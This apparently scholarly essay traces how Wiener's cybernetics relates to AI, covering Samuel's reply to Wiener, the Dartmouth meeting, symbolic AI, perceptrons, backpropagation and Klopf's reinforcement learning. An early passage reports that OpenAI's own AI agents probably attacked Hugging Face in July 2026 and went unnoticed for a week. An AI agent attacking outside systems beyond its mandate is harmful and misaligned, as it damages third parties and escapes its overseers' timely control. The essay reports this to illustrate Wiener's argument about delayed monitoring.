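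It takes two mistakes to ruin the factory owner. The factory would have stopped by itself if its program's goal had been to make only as many bottles as people would buy, and even the wrong goal would have cost him little if he had checked his sales every week. A factory with a fixed program would bankrupt him just as surely. Learning adds to the danger because he can no longer tell from the program what the factory is going to do. He has to rely on watching it, so a delay in checking does more harm.

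A delay of this kind occurred in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The attack had been over for a week before OpenAI knew that it needed to contain its own agents.

Wiener's argument fits this case well, but that does not show that it influenced anyone. The forum post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how strongly his article overlaps with later discussions of AI risk, which is also evidence of resemblance rather than influence.

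Wiener thought the trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, including when the human is the faster one. A scientist, for example, lives for a few decades but takes part in a process for which, as Wiener put it, fifty years are like a day, and so can see only a small part of where the work is leading. Wiener concluded that nobody should assume that using new powers sooner is better.

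### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. He said that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

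Samuel had written the program that was Wiener's main evidence, and his 1959 paper gives good grounds for the reply. He gave the program the rules of checkers, a list of features to consider, and what he called a sense of direction. Several early attempts at learning failed because he had not handled the sense of direction properly. With two kings against one, for example, almost every position leads to a win, so a program that looks only for winning positions may never finish the game. Samuel solved this by lowering a position's score slightly for each move it took to reach, so that the program chose the quickest win.

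He also had to specify whether having more pieces than the opponent was good or bad. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces. Learning would make it better at that game but would never lead it back to ordinary checkers. On this evidence, learning helps a program pursue the goal its programmer set but doesn't change that goal.

This is a strong answer to the genie of 1949 and the slave of 1960, which both have wishes of their own. But the monkey's paw has no will. The give-away program follows its instructions perfectly, and because of one wrong sign it gets steadily better at losing the games its programmer meant it to win. Wiener feared the same fault in a war machine. Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from doesn't rule this fault out, because an instruction may lead to intentions that the programmer would have rejected,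 as an order to make as many bottles as possible leads to keeping the furnaces lit.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out except what people put in is also ambiguous. In *God and Golem*, Wiener agrees that in one sense the designer built in all the program's intelligence. But the designer didn't foresee all its new habits, or he would have beaten it easily. As Ashby had argued about chess machines, the program also learned from its games, including games against itself.

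His choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical would not have troubled a cyberneticist much. In 1943 Wiener and his colleagues had classed human beings and homing torpedoes together as purposeful, so Wiener could have accepted that people are mechanical. He didn't need to, because a machine that follows its instructions literally is dangerous whether or not people have free will.

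Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent comments on Wiener's 1952 paper to P. R. Masani, the mathematician who edited Wiener's collected works. He disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very hard to write a satisfactory review (Samuel, 1981). He thought the 1952 paper level-headed, but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He considered these fears largely unjustified. In one draft he added that people who shared Wiener's outlook did science and civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

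Samuel assessed Wiener's forecasts fairly. Wiener had expected automatic factories fairly soon, but did not think machines were close to translating languages or doing a file clerk's work without human help. By 1981 computers had spread quickly through offices, while automatic factories were still held up by the lack of machines that could see what they were doing. Samuel nonetheless accepted Wiener's view of how such factories would affect society.

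He was right that the machines of 1960 had no will and that their goals came from the people who programmed them. But he was wrong to think that Wiener blamed the computer. *God and Golem* attacks "gadget worshipers", who welcome machines partly because they want to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener says that the danger of machines getting the upper hand is "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men held people responsible, but they disagreed about whether people can state what they want accurately enough, and notice in time when they have got it wrong. Wiener had the stronger argument, and the give-away program supports it.

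Samuel's confidence also depended on the kind of program he had written. His 1959 paper mentions another approach, in which reward and punishment train a network of randomly connected switches, but he thought it was far from practical use. The person who trains such a network specifies much less about how it works, so it is harder to argue that anything it seems to intend follows from the programmer's rules.

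In 1952 Wiener played down the danger from machines because they were much less complex than the brain. Samuel acknowledged in 1981 that new chips, with the promise of a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, had greatly narrowed the gap. He nevertheless called Wiener's conclusion "still valid", but suspected that the chips would have made Wiener more afraid.

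## The view that AI began by rejecting cybernetics

Samuel was one of about twenty people who spent part of the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth College meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Two of the meeting's organisers later denied that Wiener had influenced them, except as someone to disagree with. If they were right, AI's founders knew about cybernetics and rejected it, and the case for its influence is much weaker.

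### The founders' account

John McCarthy, the mathematician who had the idea for the meeting, put the case most bluntly in a late-1980s review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays by philosophers and sociologists. One contributor had named many earlier thinkers as influences on the field, and McCarthy replied that many of these thinkers "didn't influence me except negatively". He had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided". He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

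McCarthy reported that his colleague Marvin Minsky, who knew both Wiener and von Neumann, said neither had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas. Minsky did acknowledge the influence of McCulloch, Pitts and the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky.

McCarthy thought the new idea was to program computers rather than build special machines. In his view, Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby had not seen that this was the key, and Dartmouth was the first meeting to emphasise it in public. He granted that Turing had made the same point in print in 1950. But when he asked a panel on the history of AI, in about 1979, who had read Turing's article early in their work, nobody had.

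McCarthy (1980) had already argued, in a review of Heims's joint biography of Wiener and von Neumann, that cybernetics produced few results of lasting value because important problems need "more than just the ideas of feedback and filtering". Wiener had expected automatic factories to replace most manual labour before 1970. McCarthy thought Wiener had perhaps overlooked how hard it is to match patterns and find heuristics, the rules of thumb that save a program from trying every possibility.

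That is a fair criticism of feedback, but "analog feedback" describes only part of cybernetics. McCulloch and Pitts modeled nerve cells as either on or off, and Wiener had recommended binary computers in 1940. In 1946 Turing urged Ashby to use a computer instead of building a special machine, and Ashby later agreed that a computer could imitate the homeostat. Minsky's answer supports the view even less, because he was rejecting Wiener while accepting McCulloch and Pitts's paper, one of the two from which cybernetics began. McCulloch also chaired the Macy conferences, and Pitts was a core member.

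### Two memories of the name

McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, gives a different reason for the name "artificial intelligence". He and Minsky spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories. Afterwards he and Shannon invited papers for a book about intelligent machines. Shannon didn't want to seem arrogant and ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence, so they called it *Automata Studies*, after the abstract machines that mathematicians call automata. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. So when he had to name the Dartmouth summer project, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, but nobody has found where.

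This account of the name doesn't mention cybernetics or Wiener. The two explanations are compatible, since McCarthy said that escaping cybernetics was only one of his reasons. A timid title had hidden the goal, and calling the work "cybernetics" would also have tied it to Wiener.

But both are memories written down about thirty years later. McCarthy wrote the 1987 account without looking at documents or asking anyone else, and said that the subject needed a historian. He got at least two details wrong. He remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the figure in the proposal is $13,500. He also believed that Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition at MIT, had signed the proposal, but Selfridge isn't among its four authors.

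Mistakes like these don't show that he was wrong about his motives, which he could remember more easily than a budget. But each explanation suited the argument he was making at the time. In the review, he was replying to someone who had traced AI to predecessors he didn't want it to have. In 1987, he was arguing that Dartmouth mattered largely because it named the subject.

The proposal never uses the word "cybernetics" or mentions Wiener, but that doesn't settle the matter, because McCarthy may have been avoiding him or may just not have been thinking about him.

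### What the organisers proposed in 1955

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, asked for money to bring ten people together for two months. They based the project on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. At the Hixon Symposium in 1948, von Neumann had doubted that people could describe every mental ability so exactly.

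McCarthy was at the California Institute of Technology when it hosted that symposium, and later said that von Neumann's lecture helped start his interest in intelligent machines. This fits poorly with the claim that the older generation influenced him only negatively.

The first of the proposal's seven topics supports his memory that programming was central. The organisers argued there that if a machine can do a job, a computer can be programmed to simulate the machine, and that the main obstacle is people's inability to write the programs. But the third topic is networks of nerve cells, for which the proposal credits McCulloch and Pitts among others. The fifth is self-improvement, which the organisers expected of any truly intelligent machine. The seventh is the conjecture that creative thinking is competent thinking with some randomness added, guided by intuition.

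Each organiser also said what he would work on himself.

| Organiser | Plan for the summer |
|---|---|
| Shannon | Apply information theory to computers and brain models; develop brain models alongside the environments they adapt to, starting with simple ones |
| Minsky | Design a machine that learns by trial and error and forms a model of its surroundings |
| Rochester | Make a machine original, with randomness as part of the method |
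| McCarthy | Construct a language in which a computer can make conjectures and refer to itself |

Minsky started from a machine that varies its responses until a signal of success or failure trains it to seek a goal. He thought this would be painfully slow in a complicated environment unless the machine could also form abstractions from what it sensed and did. With those abstractions, it could test solutions in an internal model before trying them in the world, and its experiments would then look clever. Ashby recommended the same shortcut in his amplifier paper, but Minsky cited only his own dissertation, so this is only a resemblance.

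Rochester's sources are easier to trace. He took from Craik the idea that we think by building small engines in the brain that simulate the world, and he gave the page number. He also cited Lashley's paper from the Hixon Symposium. He saw two ways to make a machine original. One was to find out how the brain produces originality and copy that, and the other was to choose some problems and write a program to solve them. He had so far put most of his effort into the first. McCarthy later recalled that the organisers were interested in human behaviour only as a clue to methods that might work, but Rochester had mainly been following up such clues.

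McCarthy's own plan contains the clearest break with cybernetics. He wrote that applying trial and error directly to the relation between the senses and movement would "not lead to any very complicated behavior". He thought a machine would have to apply it at a higher level, by forming conjectures in a language and testing them. This is a serious criticism of the homeostat, which tried one setting after another and could not state what it had learned. But McCarthy still relied on trial and error, with the machine trying sentences instead of settings.

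In 1955, one of the four organisers was planning the kind of work that later became symbolic AI. The other three were still studying brains, adaptation or guided randomness.

### Who came to Dartmouth

Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher who stayed the whole summer, kept detailed notes, which his widow uses in her history of the meeting, *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. He listed twenty people who came, including Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow. Bigelow had worked with Wiener on the anti-aircraft predictor. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, he and McCulloch belonged to the core group at the first Macy conference in 1946.

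Wiener is not on Solomonoff's list. Trenchard More, who stood in for Rochester for three weeks, listed Wiener thirtieth of 32 names, but his list mixes people who came with people whom somebody had suggested. McCarthy's later mailing list of people interested in AI includes Ashby, Bigelow and McCulloch, but not Wiener. If the organisers were avoiding anyone, they were probably avoiding Wiener himself rather than cyberneticians in general.

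Some of those present had come to AI through cybernetics, and for Solomonoff "artificial intelligence" was a new name for something he was already doing. In 1950 he told a girlfriend that cybernetics had been his main interest for four or five years. Wiener's circle chose the word only in 1947, so he must have been using it loosely for thinking machines in general.

Ashby spoke about the homeostat on 23 July. The notes record two problems he had already described in *Design for a Brain*: the machine did not retain its earlier solutions, and its search time grew exponentially with the number of units.

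Solomonoff also compared Ashby with McCarthy, who thought the only real problem was how to speed up the search for an answer. Ashby felt the same, Solomonoff wrote, "but has fewer ideas". This is one listener's private opinion, but he wrote it at the time, so it is better evidence of how the two groups differed than McCarthy's recollections from the 1980s. It suggests that the younger researchers were working on the same problem as Ashby but had lost patience with his solution.

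The audience on a typical day was between three and eight people. On 24 July there were seven, including Ashby and McCulloch. On 7 August McCarthy sounded out the others about a joint project on chess, but Minsky strongly opposed it and it went no further. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that there was no real joint work, and that people already working on AI mostly carried on as before. Umpleby's claim that the brain researchers and the programmers split at Dartmouth oversimplifies what happened, because they had hardly been working together and few of them changed course that summer.

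### What the archives add

The historian Ronald Kline used unpublished records of the period in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011). He describes the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI as complex, and includes automata studies in a story that people usually tell as a contest between two sides. This helps because the fields overlapped. While McCarthy was planning the Dartmouth conference, he was also editing *Automata Studies*, which included Ashby's amplifier paper. For a few years in the mid-1950s, the same people could belong to all three fields.

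Grace Solomonoff, apparently relying on Kline, reports that some people consider Dartmouth's reputation as the birthplace of AI "a piece of AI mythology". She also reports that the meeting introduced Newell and Simon's symbolic approach as a rival to brain modelling, and that Minsky moved from brain modelling to the symbolic approach afterwards.

She also quotes the Rockefeller Foundation's correspondence. In 1955 McCarthy had to explain the proposal to Robert Morison, the Foundation's director of biological and medical research. Morison called the subject "this new field of mathematical models for thought" and offered about half of what the organisers wanted as a "modest gamble". McCarthy later insisted that AI began as a branch of computer science and not of psychology, but its first funder saw it as a theory of thinking and funded it from the same area of science that had supported much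 of cybernetics.

Minsky's change of direction is the best evidence of a break around 1956. He had written his doctoral thesis on networks of nerve cells and built a machine to simulate their learning. In a tribute to Ray Solomonoff, he wrote that none of his theories about training such networks had seemed likely to lead to high-level ideas, and that Solomonoff's scheme for making predictions from patterns of symbols had "completely replaced my older approach". The tribute was written for a dead friend and is probably generous about his influence. Grace Solomonoff herself considers Newell and Simon by far the most influential of those present in turning AI towards symbols. But Minsky left the networks for lack of progress rather than because of a quarrel with Wiener.

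Other historians disagree about how much the summer changed. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind*, says that it didn't change any participant's research, but she overlooks Minsky. She adds that cybernetic ideas about intelligence remained prevalent for several more years. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, says that the summer distinguished AI from several related efforts. Both can be right, because a field can be named years before it develops its own methods.

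### Minsky's survey of 1961

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (January 1961) reviews problem-solving programs under five headings: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Minsky was one of AI's founders, so if the field had rejected cybernetics, his survey ought to show it.

Minsky begins with Ashby's problem, which is that searching through every possibility nearly always takes too long. In a footnote, he calls Ashby's discussion "excellent" and cites two of Ashby's works, but dismisses ultrastability as "little more than the property of a machine to search until something stops it".

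This is a reasonable description of the homeostat, which used no information from a failed setting except that it had failed. Minsky wanted machines to use partial success as well. His simplest method is hill-climbing, in which the machine changes each of its settings slightly, checks which changes improve the result, moves in that direction and repeats. With 20 settings, it needs about 20 small tests to choose each step, whereas trying every combination would take 10²⁰ tests if each setting had ten positions.

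Minsky says that engineers had already studied many such systems as "adaptive" or "self-optimizing" servomechanisms. In one version, each unit makes small random changes to its own setting, and the machine correlates these with changes in the result. When he explains this method, Minsky refers the reader to Wiener's passage on "informative feedback" for a similar technique.

Minsky also explained why this inheritance wasn't enough. Hill-climbing works only if small changes have small effects. In hard problems, most small changes have no effect and a few have very large ones, which he called the "Mesa Phenomenon" after flat-topped hills. For example, a combination lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations. If the lock clicked whenever a dial reached its right digit, a thief would need at most 40 trials, but a good lock gives no sign until all four are right. Feedback can't guide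 the search while the error signal stays the same. Minsky therefore expected an intelligent machine to need several mechanisms arranged in hierarchies, and he relied on recognising types of problem and on planning to shrink the search.

Minsky spends a paragraph on the old dispute about purpose. Scientists had warned against explaining things by their goals, but he writes that "it is hard to see how one can solve problems without thoughts of purposes". He thinks the real difficulty is technical, since a program can't wait for a distant outcome before it chooses what to do now. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues had devoted a whole paper to defending the idea that a machine can have a purpose. Minsky treats that idea as hardly controversial any more, as Dupuy's thesis would predict.

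### Symbolic AI's picture of the mind

Minsky's survey still included nerve nets and servomechanisms. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a more distinctive picture of AI. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. It and Samuel's checkers program were the only working programs with results to report at Dartmouth. Newell, Simon and Shaw then began the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they described in a 1959 report.

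Newell and Simon thought of a person and a computer as two examples of the same kind of system, one that stores symbols and transforms them by rules. To explain how somebody solves a puzzle, they wrote a program that went through similar steps, and compared its printed record with what people said while thinking aloud about the same puzzle. Their explanation didn't refer to nerve cells or the body. It differed from both cybernetic accounts, since Ashby thought a mind kept an animal stable in its surroundings, and McCulloch and Pitts thought of reasoning as the activity of a network of cells.

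GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared its present situation with its goal, picked a difference, and looked up an action known to reduce that kind of difference. If it couldn't yet take the action, it made the missing condition a new goal and started again.

Suppose a robot in the kitchen has to fetch a parcel from a locked shed 20 metres away, and the key is upstairs. The General Problem Solver (GPS) worked on logic and puzzles, but the method would be the same.

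| Goal | Difference | Action that reduces it | What the action still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in the kitchen | The parcel is in the shed | Carry the parcel | The robot in the shed |
| Robot in the shed | The robot is outside it | Walk in | The shed unlocked |
| Shed unlocked | The shed is locked | Go to the door and turn the key | The key in the robot's hand |
| Key in hand | The key is upstairs | Fetch the key | Nothing |

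The program works down the table until it finds an action that needs nothing else done first. Then it carries out the actions from the bottom up, fetching the key, unlocking the shed, walking in and bringing the parcel back.

### Is reducing a difference a kind of feedback?

In 1980 McCarthy, who had named AI to get away from feedback, defined Wiener's feedback as comparing the output of a process with a goal and using the difference to control the process. The General Problem Solver (GPS), the best-known program of early symbolic AI, fits this definition of feedback well.

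But the robot example shows how much the definition leaves out. A loop that kept reducing the distance to the parcel would take the robot across the garden and hold it against the locked door. GPS would send it upstairs first, away from the parcel, because GPS chooses an action by the type of difference, not the size. A steering engine doesn't need such detours because it can only turn the rudder.

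The steering engine can cope with an unexpected heavy load because it keeps measuring the tiller's position. GPS couldn't adjust in this way, because it compared one description in its memory with another. If somebody moved the key to the hall after the program had made its plan, the robot would still go upstairs. The cyberneticians had worked on acting well despite disturbances, while Newell and Simon worked on finding the right order of steps when nothing interferes.

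The mathematics is different as well. Nobody could use the servo engineers' stability calculation to predict whether GPS would solve a problem. That depended on how many possibilities it had to examine and whether its programmers had given it a good table of differences and actions. GPS therefore owes little of its method to the theory of feedback.

Simon knew that theory. In 1952 he published an article in *Econometrica* that treated a factory as a servomechanism, in which the difference between actual and target stock sets the rate of production and customers' orders are the disturbance. So five years before work on GPS began, one of its designers had written equations for a system that acts to reduce a difference. He could easily have carried the general idea over to GPS without the equations, but his knowing the theory doesn't prove that he did.

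Newell's connection to cybernetics was through Selfridge, whom Grace Solomonoff describes as connected with Wiener's cybernetics group. Newell later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that he started working on AI after Selfridge visited RAND in 1954 and talked about a program that recognised patterns. Selfridge therefore links Wiener's circle to symbolic AI, but he gave Newell an example of a computer doing something other than arithmetic, not the theory of feedback.

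### Licklider and the money

In 1958 Minsky and McCarthy asked Jerome Wiesner for support to start an AI project at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. According to *The Dartmouth Conference*, Wiesner was enthusiastic, and McCarthy thought that Dartmouth had prepared the way. The project, which was supposed to have escaped cybernetics, began in the laboratory where McCulloch, one of the leaders of cybernetics, worked.

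Much larger sums came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department. In his review, McCarthy gives most of the credit to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Around 1960 Licklider sat on the Air Force's scientific advisory board, where he argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the basic science they needed. ARPA offered to create an office and a budget for that science if he would run it, and he took the post in 1962. He and his successors counted AI among the relevant subjects. McCarthy thought that AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and engineers.

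Licklider had close ties to cybernetics. During the war he studied how well aircrews could understand speech through noise. In a 1988 interview he recalled going faithfully to Wiener's weekly gatherings in Cambridge after the war, and in 1950 he spoke about distorted speech at a Macy conference. His article *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He saw this regulated system as a stage in the development of a machine mind. He expected machines eventually to do most of the thinking by themselves, but thought the partnership might last for years or centuries before then.

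In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards argues that Cold War planners came to imagine the world as a closed system that people could watch and control through computers. Their model was SAGE, the Air Force network that collected radar reports and directed fighters towards enemy bombers. Such a system includes its operators as parts, so its designers wanted to describe people in the same terms as the equipment. They could then also ask which parts of an operator's thinking a machine might take over. For Edwards, the picture of the mind as an information processor and the picture of a world under central control supported each other. Galison says something similar about Wiener's gunner, but Edwards applies it to a whole defence system, and to AI as well as cybernetics.

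Several facts support him. Licklider justified his office by citing the needs of command and control. Newell helped simulate an air-defence centre at RAND before he wrote programs that reasoned. In his 1961 survey, Minsky summarises work he did at Lincoln Laboratory, where engineers had designed SAGE, and acknowledges support from the Army, Navy and Air Force.

It is harder to show that the money shaped what the researchers thought. A program that proves geometry theorems doesn't command anything, and ARPA paid for a good deal of work just as remote from air defence. From 1969, Congress restricted military funding to research with a military purpose, which it would hardly have needed to do if all the research had already had one. Even after that, MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* presented the search for principles of intelligent behaviour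 as what united its goals, including vision-guided robots and computers that understand ordinary language.

Military funding can't explain why symbolic AI prospered and cybernetics didn't, because the cybernetics laboratory at Illinois depended on it too. AI had the advantage of an ARPA office whose head, Licklider, wanted better computing and could choose whom to fund without consulting scientists in older fields. He is the best-documented link between Wiener's circle and the growth of AI, but he influenced it by funding other people's research programs, which mostly followed McCarthy, Newell and Simon.

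## Whether cybernetic ideas survived in neural networks, reinforcement learning and robotics

Most of today's AI relies on neural networks, whose connection strengths change with learning, and often on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It does not descend from the General Problem Solver. Neural networks go back to cybernetics, though symbolic AI once pushed them aside.

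In 2018 Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, concluded that Wiener's agenda had come to dominate "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". *On AI vs/as cybernetics* reproduces the passage, which links Wiener's vision to statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory, and McCarthy's to logic. Whether cybernetics itself prevailed depends on how much of its picture of machines was adopted along with its techniques.

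### The perceptron and its critics

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, added learning to the McCulloch–Pitts neuron. His perceptron, which he developed between 1957 and 1961 with money from the US Navy, multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and fired if the sum reached a threshold. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the Mark I, the only version he built in hardware. It had 400 photoelectric cells, and electric motors adjusted its weights as it learned.

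The weights change only after a mistake. If a cell doesn't fire when it should, the weight of each active input goes up. If it fires when it shouldn't, those weights go down. Suppose a cell has two inputs, fires when their weighted sum is at least 1, and must learn to fire when either or both are on. Both weights start at 0. When the first input comes on alone, the cell wrongly doesn't fire, so that input's weight rises to 1. The same happens with the second input, and the cell then responds correctly to all four combinations of inputs.

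A perceptron adjusts its weights in response to errors, which is feedback in the cybernetic sense. This is more efficient than the homeostat's random search because each error determines which weights to change and in which direction. Talk of machine minds also continued with the perceptron. In July 1958 *The New York Times* called it an "embryo" and reported that the finished machine would recognise its surroundings "without human training or control".

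In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn certain simple tasks, such as firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the perceptron has threshold θ and weights w₁ and w₂. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ > 0. It must fire when either input alone is on, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so it also fires when both are on.

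McCulloch and Pitts could have built a network for this task in 1943 with three of their cells, but somebody would have had to work out the wiring. Rosenblatt's rule couldn't find the wiring because it requires the correct output for each cell, and nobody had specified that for the cells in the middle. Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, called this the central problem of networks with several layers.

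Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?* (1988). Cybernetics has two daughters, one who builds models of the mind from simplified nerve cells and another who uses computer programs. They get on well until "Lord DARPA" arrives with the Defense Department's money. The jealous programming sister then sends Minsky and Papert to kill her sister, like the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

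Papert admitted some hostility, and annoyance that money and effort were going into misleading applications. But he denied having shown that neural networks were hopeless, and wrote that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. A small perceptron can tell triangles from squares, for example, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is a single connected object. He blamed the way people read the book on a habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that explains everything. Papert was defending himself, but he was right that the theorem applies only to single-layer networks.

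The book also came from a well-funded part of the field. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research between 1964 and 1974. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and work on neural networks mostly continued outside AI.

Papert's fairy tale makes cybernetics the mother of both approaches, which contradicts McCarthy's claim that it influenced him only negatively. But Papert was parodying the story that supporters of neural networks told. In his 1991 talk, *Seymour Papert Presentation, NECC June 1991*, he gave AI two separate origins and linked the biological one to Wiener. Klopf's account is better evidence that both approaches came from cybernetics, because he wrote it in 1972, before neural networks became fashionable again. He discussed both neural networks and the programs of Newell, Simon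 and Samuel under the heading "Cybernetics", and wrote that Wiener and Ashby had influenced people in both camps, but didn't say how.

### Errors sent backwards

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation, the method that revived neural networks, widely known. Others had worked out versions of it since 1970. Backpropagation solves the problem of the middle cells by calculating how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly.

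Suppose an input of 1 passes through two successive connections, with weights of 0.5 and 2. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the target is 0, so the error is 1. The signal reaching the second connection is 0.5, so a small change in the second weight changes the output by half as much. A small change in the first weight changes the output by twice as much, because the second connection doubles it. With a step size of 0.1, the method subtracts 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 from the first weight and 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the second. The new weights, 0.3 and 1.95, give an output of 0.585. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to the signal at each cell, because otherwise several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't.

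Part of this method has a traceable connection to Wiener's wartime predictor. The predictor used the weights that minimised the average squared error, which Wiener calculated from the statistics of the signal. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford found a way to approach the same weights through small corrections, without knowing the statistics in advance. After each example, they changed each weight by the error times its input times a small step size. The correction to the second weight in the example above follows this rule exactly. Rumelhart and his colleagues presented backpropagation as a generalisation of the rule to several layers.

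This reuse of a method is better evidence of influence than a shared enthusiasm for brains. But mathematicians had been minimising squared errors since about 1800, so Wiener was one contributor to a long tradition.

A trained network also differs from the machines Wiener had in mind, such as a ship's steering engine, which keeps correcting for as long as the ship sails. Engineers usually stop adjusting a network's weights when training ends, and the network can then label a photograph in a single pass without any check on whether the label is right.

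Papert was unimpressed by the revival. In one of its standard demonstrations, a network learned the task he and Minsky had shown to be impossible with one layer, but it took 2,232 rounds of training on the four possible pairs of inputs. He and Minsky thought the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because nobody had shown that they would work on problems of realistic size. Papert added that the demonstrations could easily have run on the computers of 1970, so he attributed the revival to changes in intellectual fashion.

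His warning was fair in 1988 but proved wrong. In 2012 Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 17%, against about 27% for its rivals, as one researcher recalled to Cardon and colleagues. The same researcher said that when somebody asked Yann LeCun whether these networks differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, LeCun answered that they were exactly the same.

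### What a citation count can show

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the rise and fall of the two approaches. In February 2018 they collected three sets of publications from Web of Science, a database of scholarly articles.

| Set | Examples of search terms | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | "artificial intelligence" | 27,656 |
| Symbolic | "expert system", "theorem prover", "lisp" | 65,522 |
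| Connectionist (neural networks) | "perceptron", "artificial neural network", "deep learning" | 106,278 |

They took the 100 authors cited most in the articles on artificial intelligence and linked those cited in the same articles. A clustering program divided them into two groups, with Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart at the centre of one and McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon at the centre of the other. They then used the other two sets to compare the influence of each approach's publications from 1935 to 2005, allowing for the growth in publishing. Neural networks led in the early years of cybernetics, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led again after that.

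That last date is surprising, because Cardon and colleagues also say that 1995 to 2007 was a bad time for neural networks, when conferences rejected papers about them. The graph probably reflects what later authors cited. A paper that few people wanted in 1998 counts heavily in the graph if thousands cite it in 2015. The early lead probably has the same cause, since people who write about deep learning now still cite McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper.

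The study is therefore good evidence that researchers on neural networks kept citing one of the two founding papers of cybernetics. It offers little evidence about Wiener or Ashby, because none of the search terms concerns feedback, regulation or cybernetics. Cardon and colleagues count cybernetics as connectionist from the start, which fits the perceptron but not the homeostat, which had no neural network.

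Hinton is similarly selective about the field's origins. In a 2017 interview that Cardon and colleagues quote, he said that von Neumann and Turing were much more inspired by the brain than by symbolic logic, and that both died too young for people to hear their view. He saw himself as taking up an older programme, but he doesn't mention Wiener or Ashby in this passage.

### Klopf's quarrel with Ashby

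Reinforcement learning has a more direct link to Ashby, though the link began as an attack on his view. A. Harry Klopf, working at an Air Force research laboratory, quoted Ashby's conclusion that much, if not all, of normal adult behaviour aims at homeostasis, the body's steady state. Klopf thought this got the goal wrong. He used "homeostat" for any system that uses feedback to reach or keep a steady state, and coined "heterostat" for one that uses feedback to maximize some internal quantity. He thought animals were heterostats, and that they kept themselves in a steady state only because they had to survive to pursue anything else.

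Klopf reached this idea by guessing that brains and societies work in the same way, so that a nerve cell is like a person. Since Aristotle held that people seek happiness, Klopf reasoned that the nerve cell must be a hedonist too, with excitation as its pleasure and inhibition as its pain. He admitted that this was less than rigorous, but it gave him a rule for learning. If more excitation arrives within about a second after a cell fires, the cell strengthens the exciting connections that had just made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibiting connections that were active at the time.

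Klopf's rule was also his answer to the problem of training networks with several layers. Each cell pursues its own reward, so nobody has to work out what it should have done. He blamed the disappointing results of earlier learning machines on their lack of reward-seeking parts. He then extended the theory to families, cities and nations, giving it a scope as broad as that of early cybernetics.

The Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to explore his ideas. According to the final report by Barto and Sutton (1981), it ran from September 1977 to August 1980 and studied whether goal-seeking elements could serve as components of intelligent machines. Two of its directors, William Kilmer and Michael Arbib, had worked with McCulloch, so the project was connected to the American cyberneticians through them, as well as to Ashby through written work.

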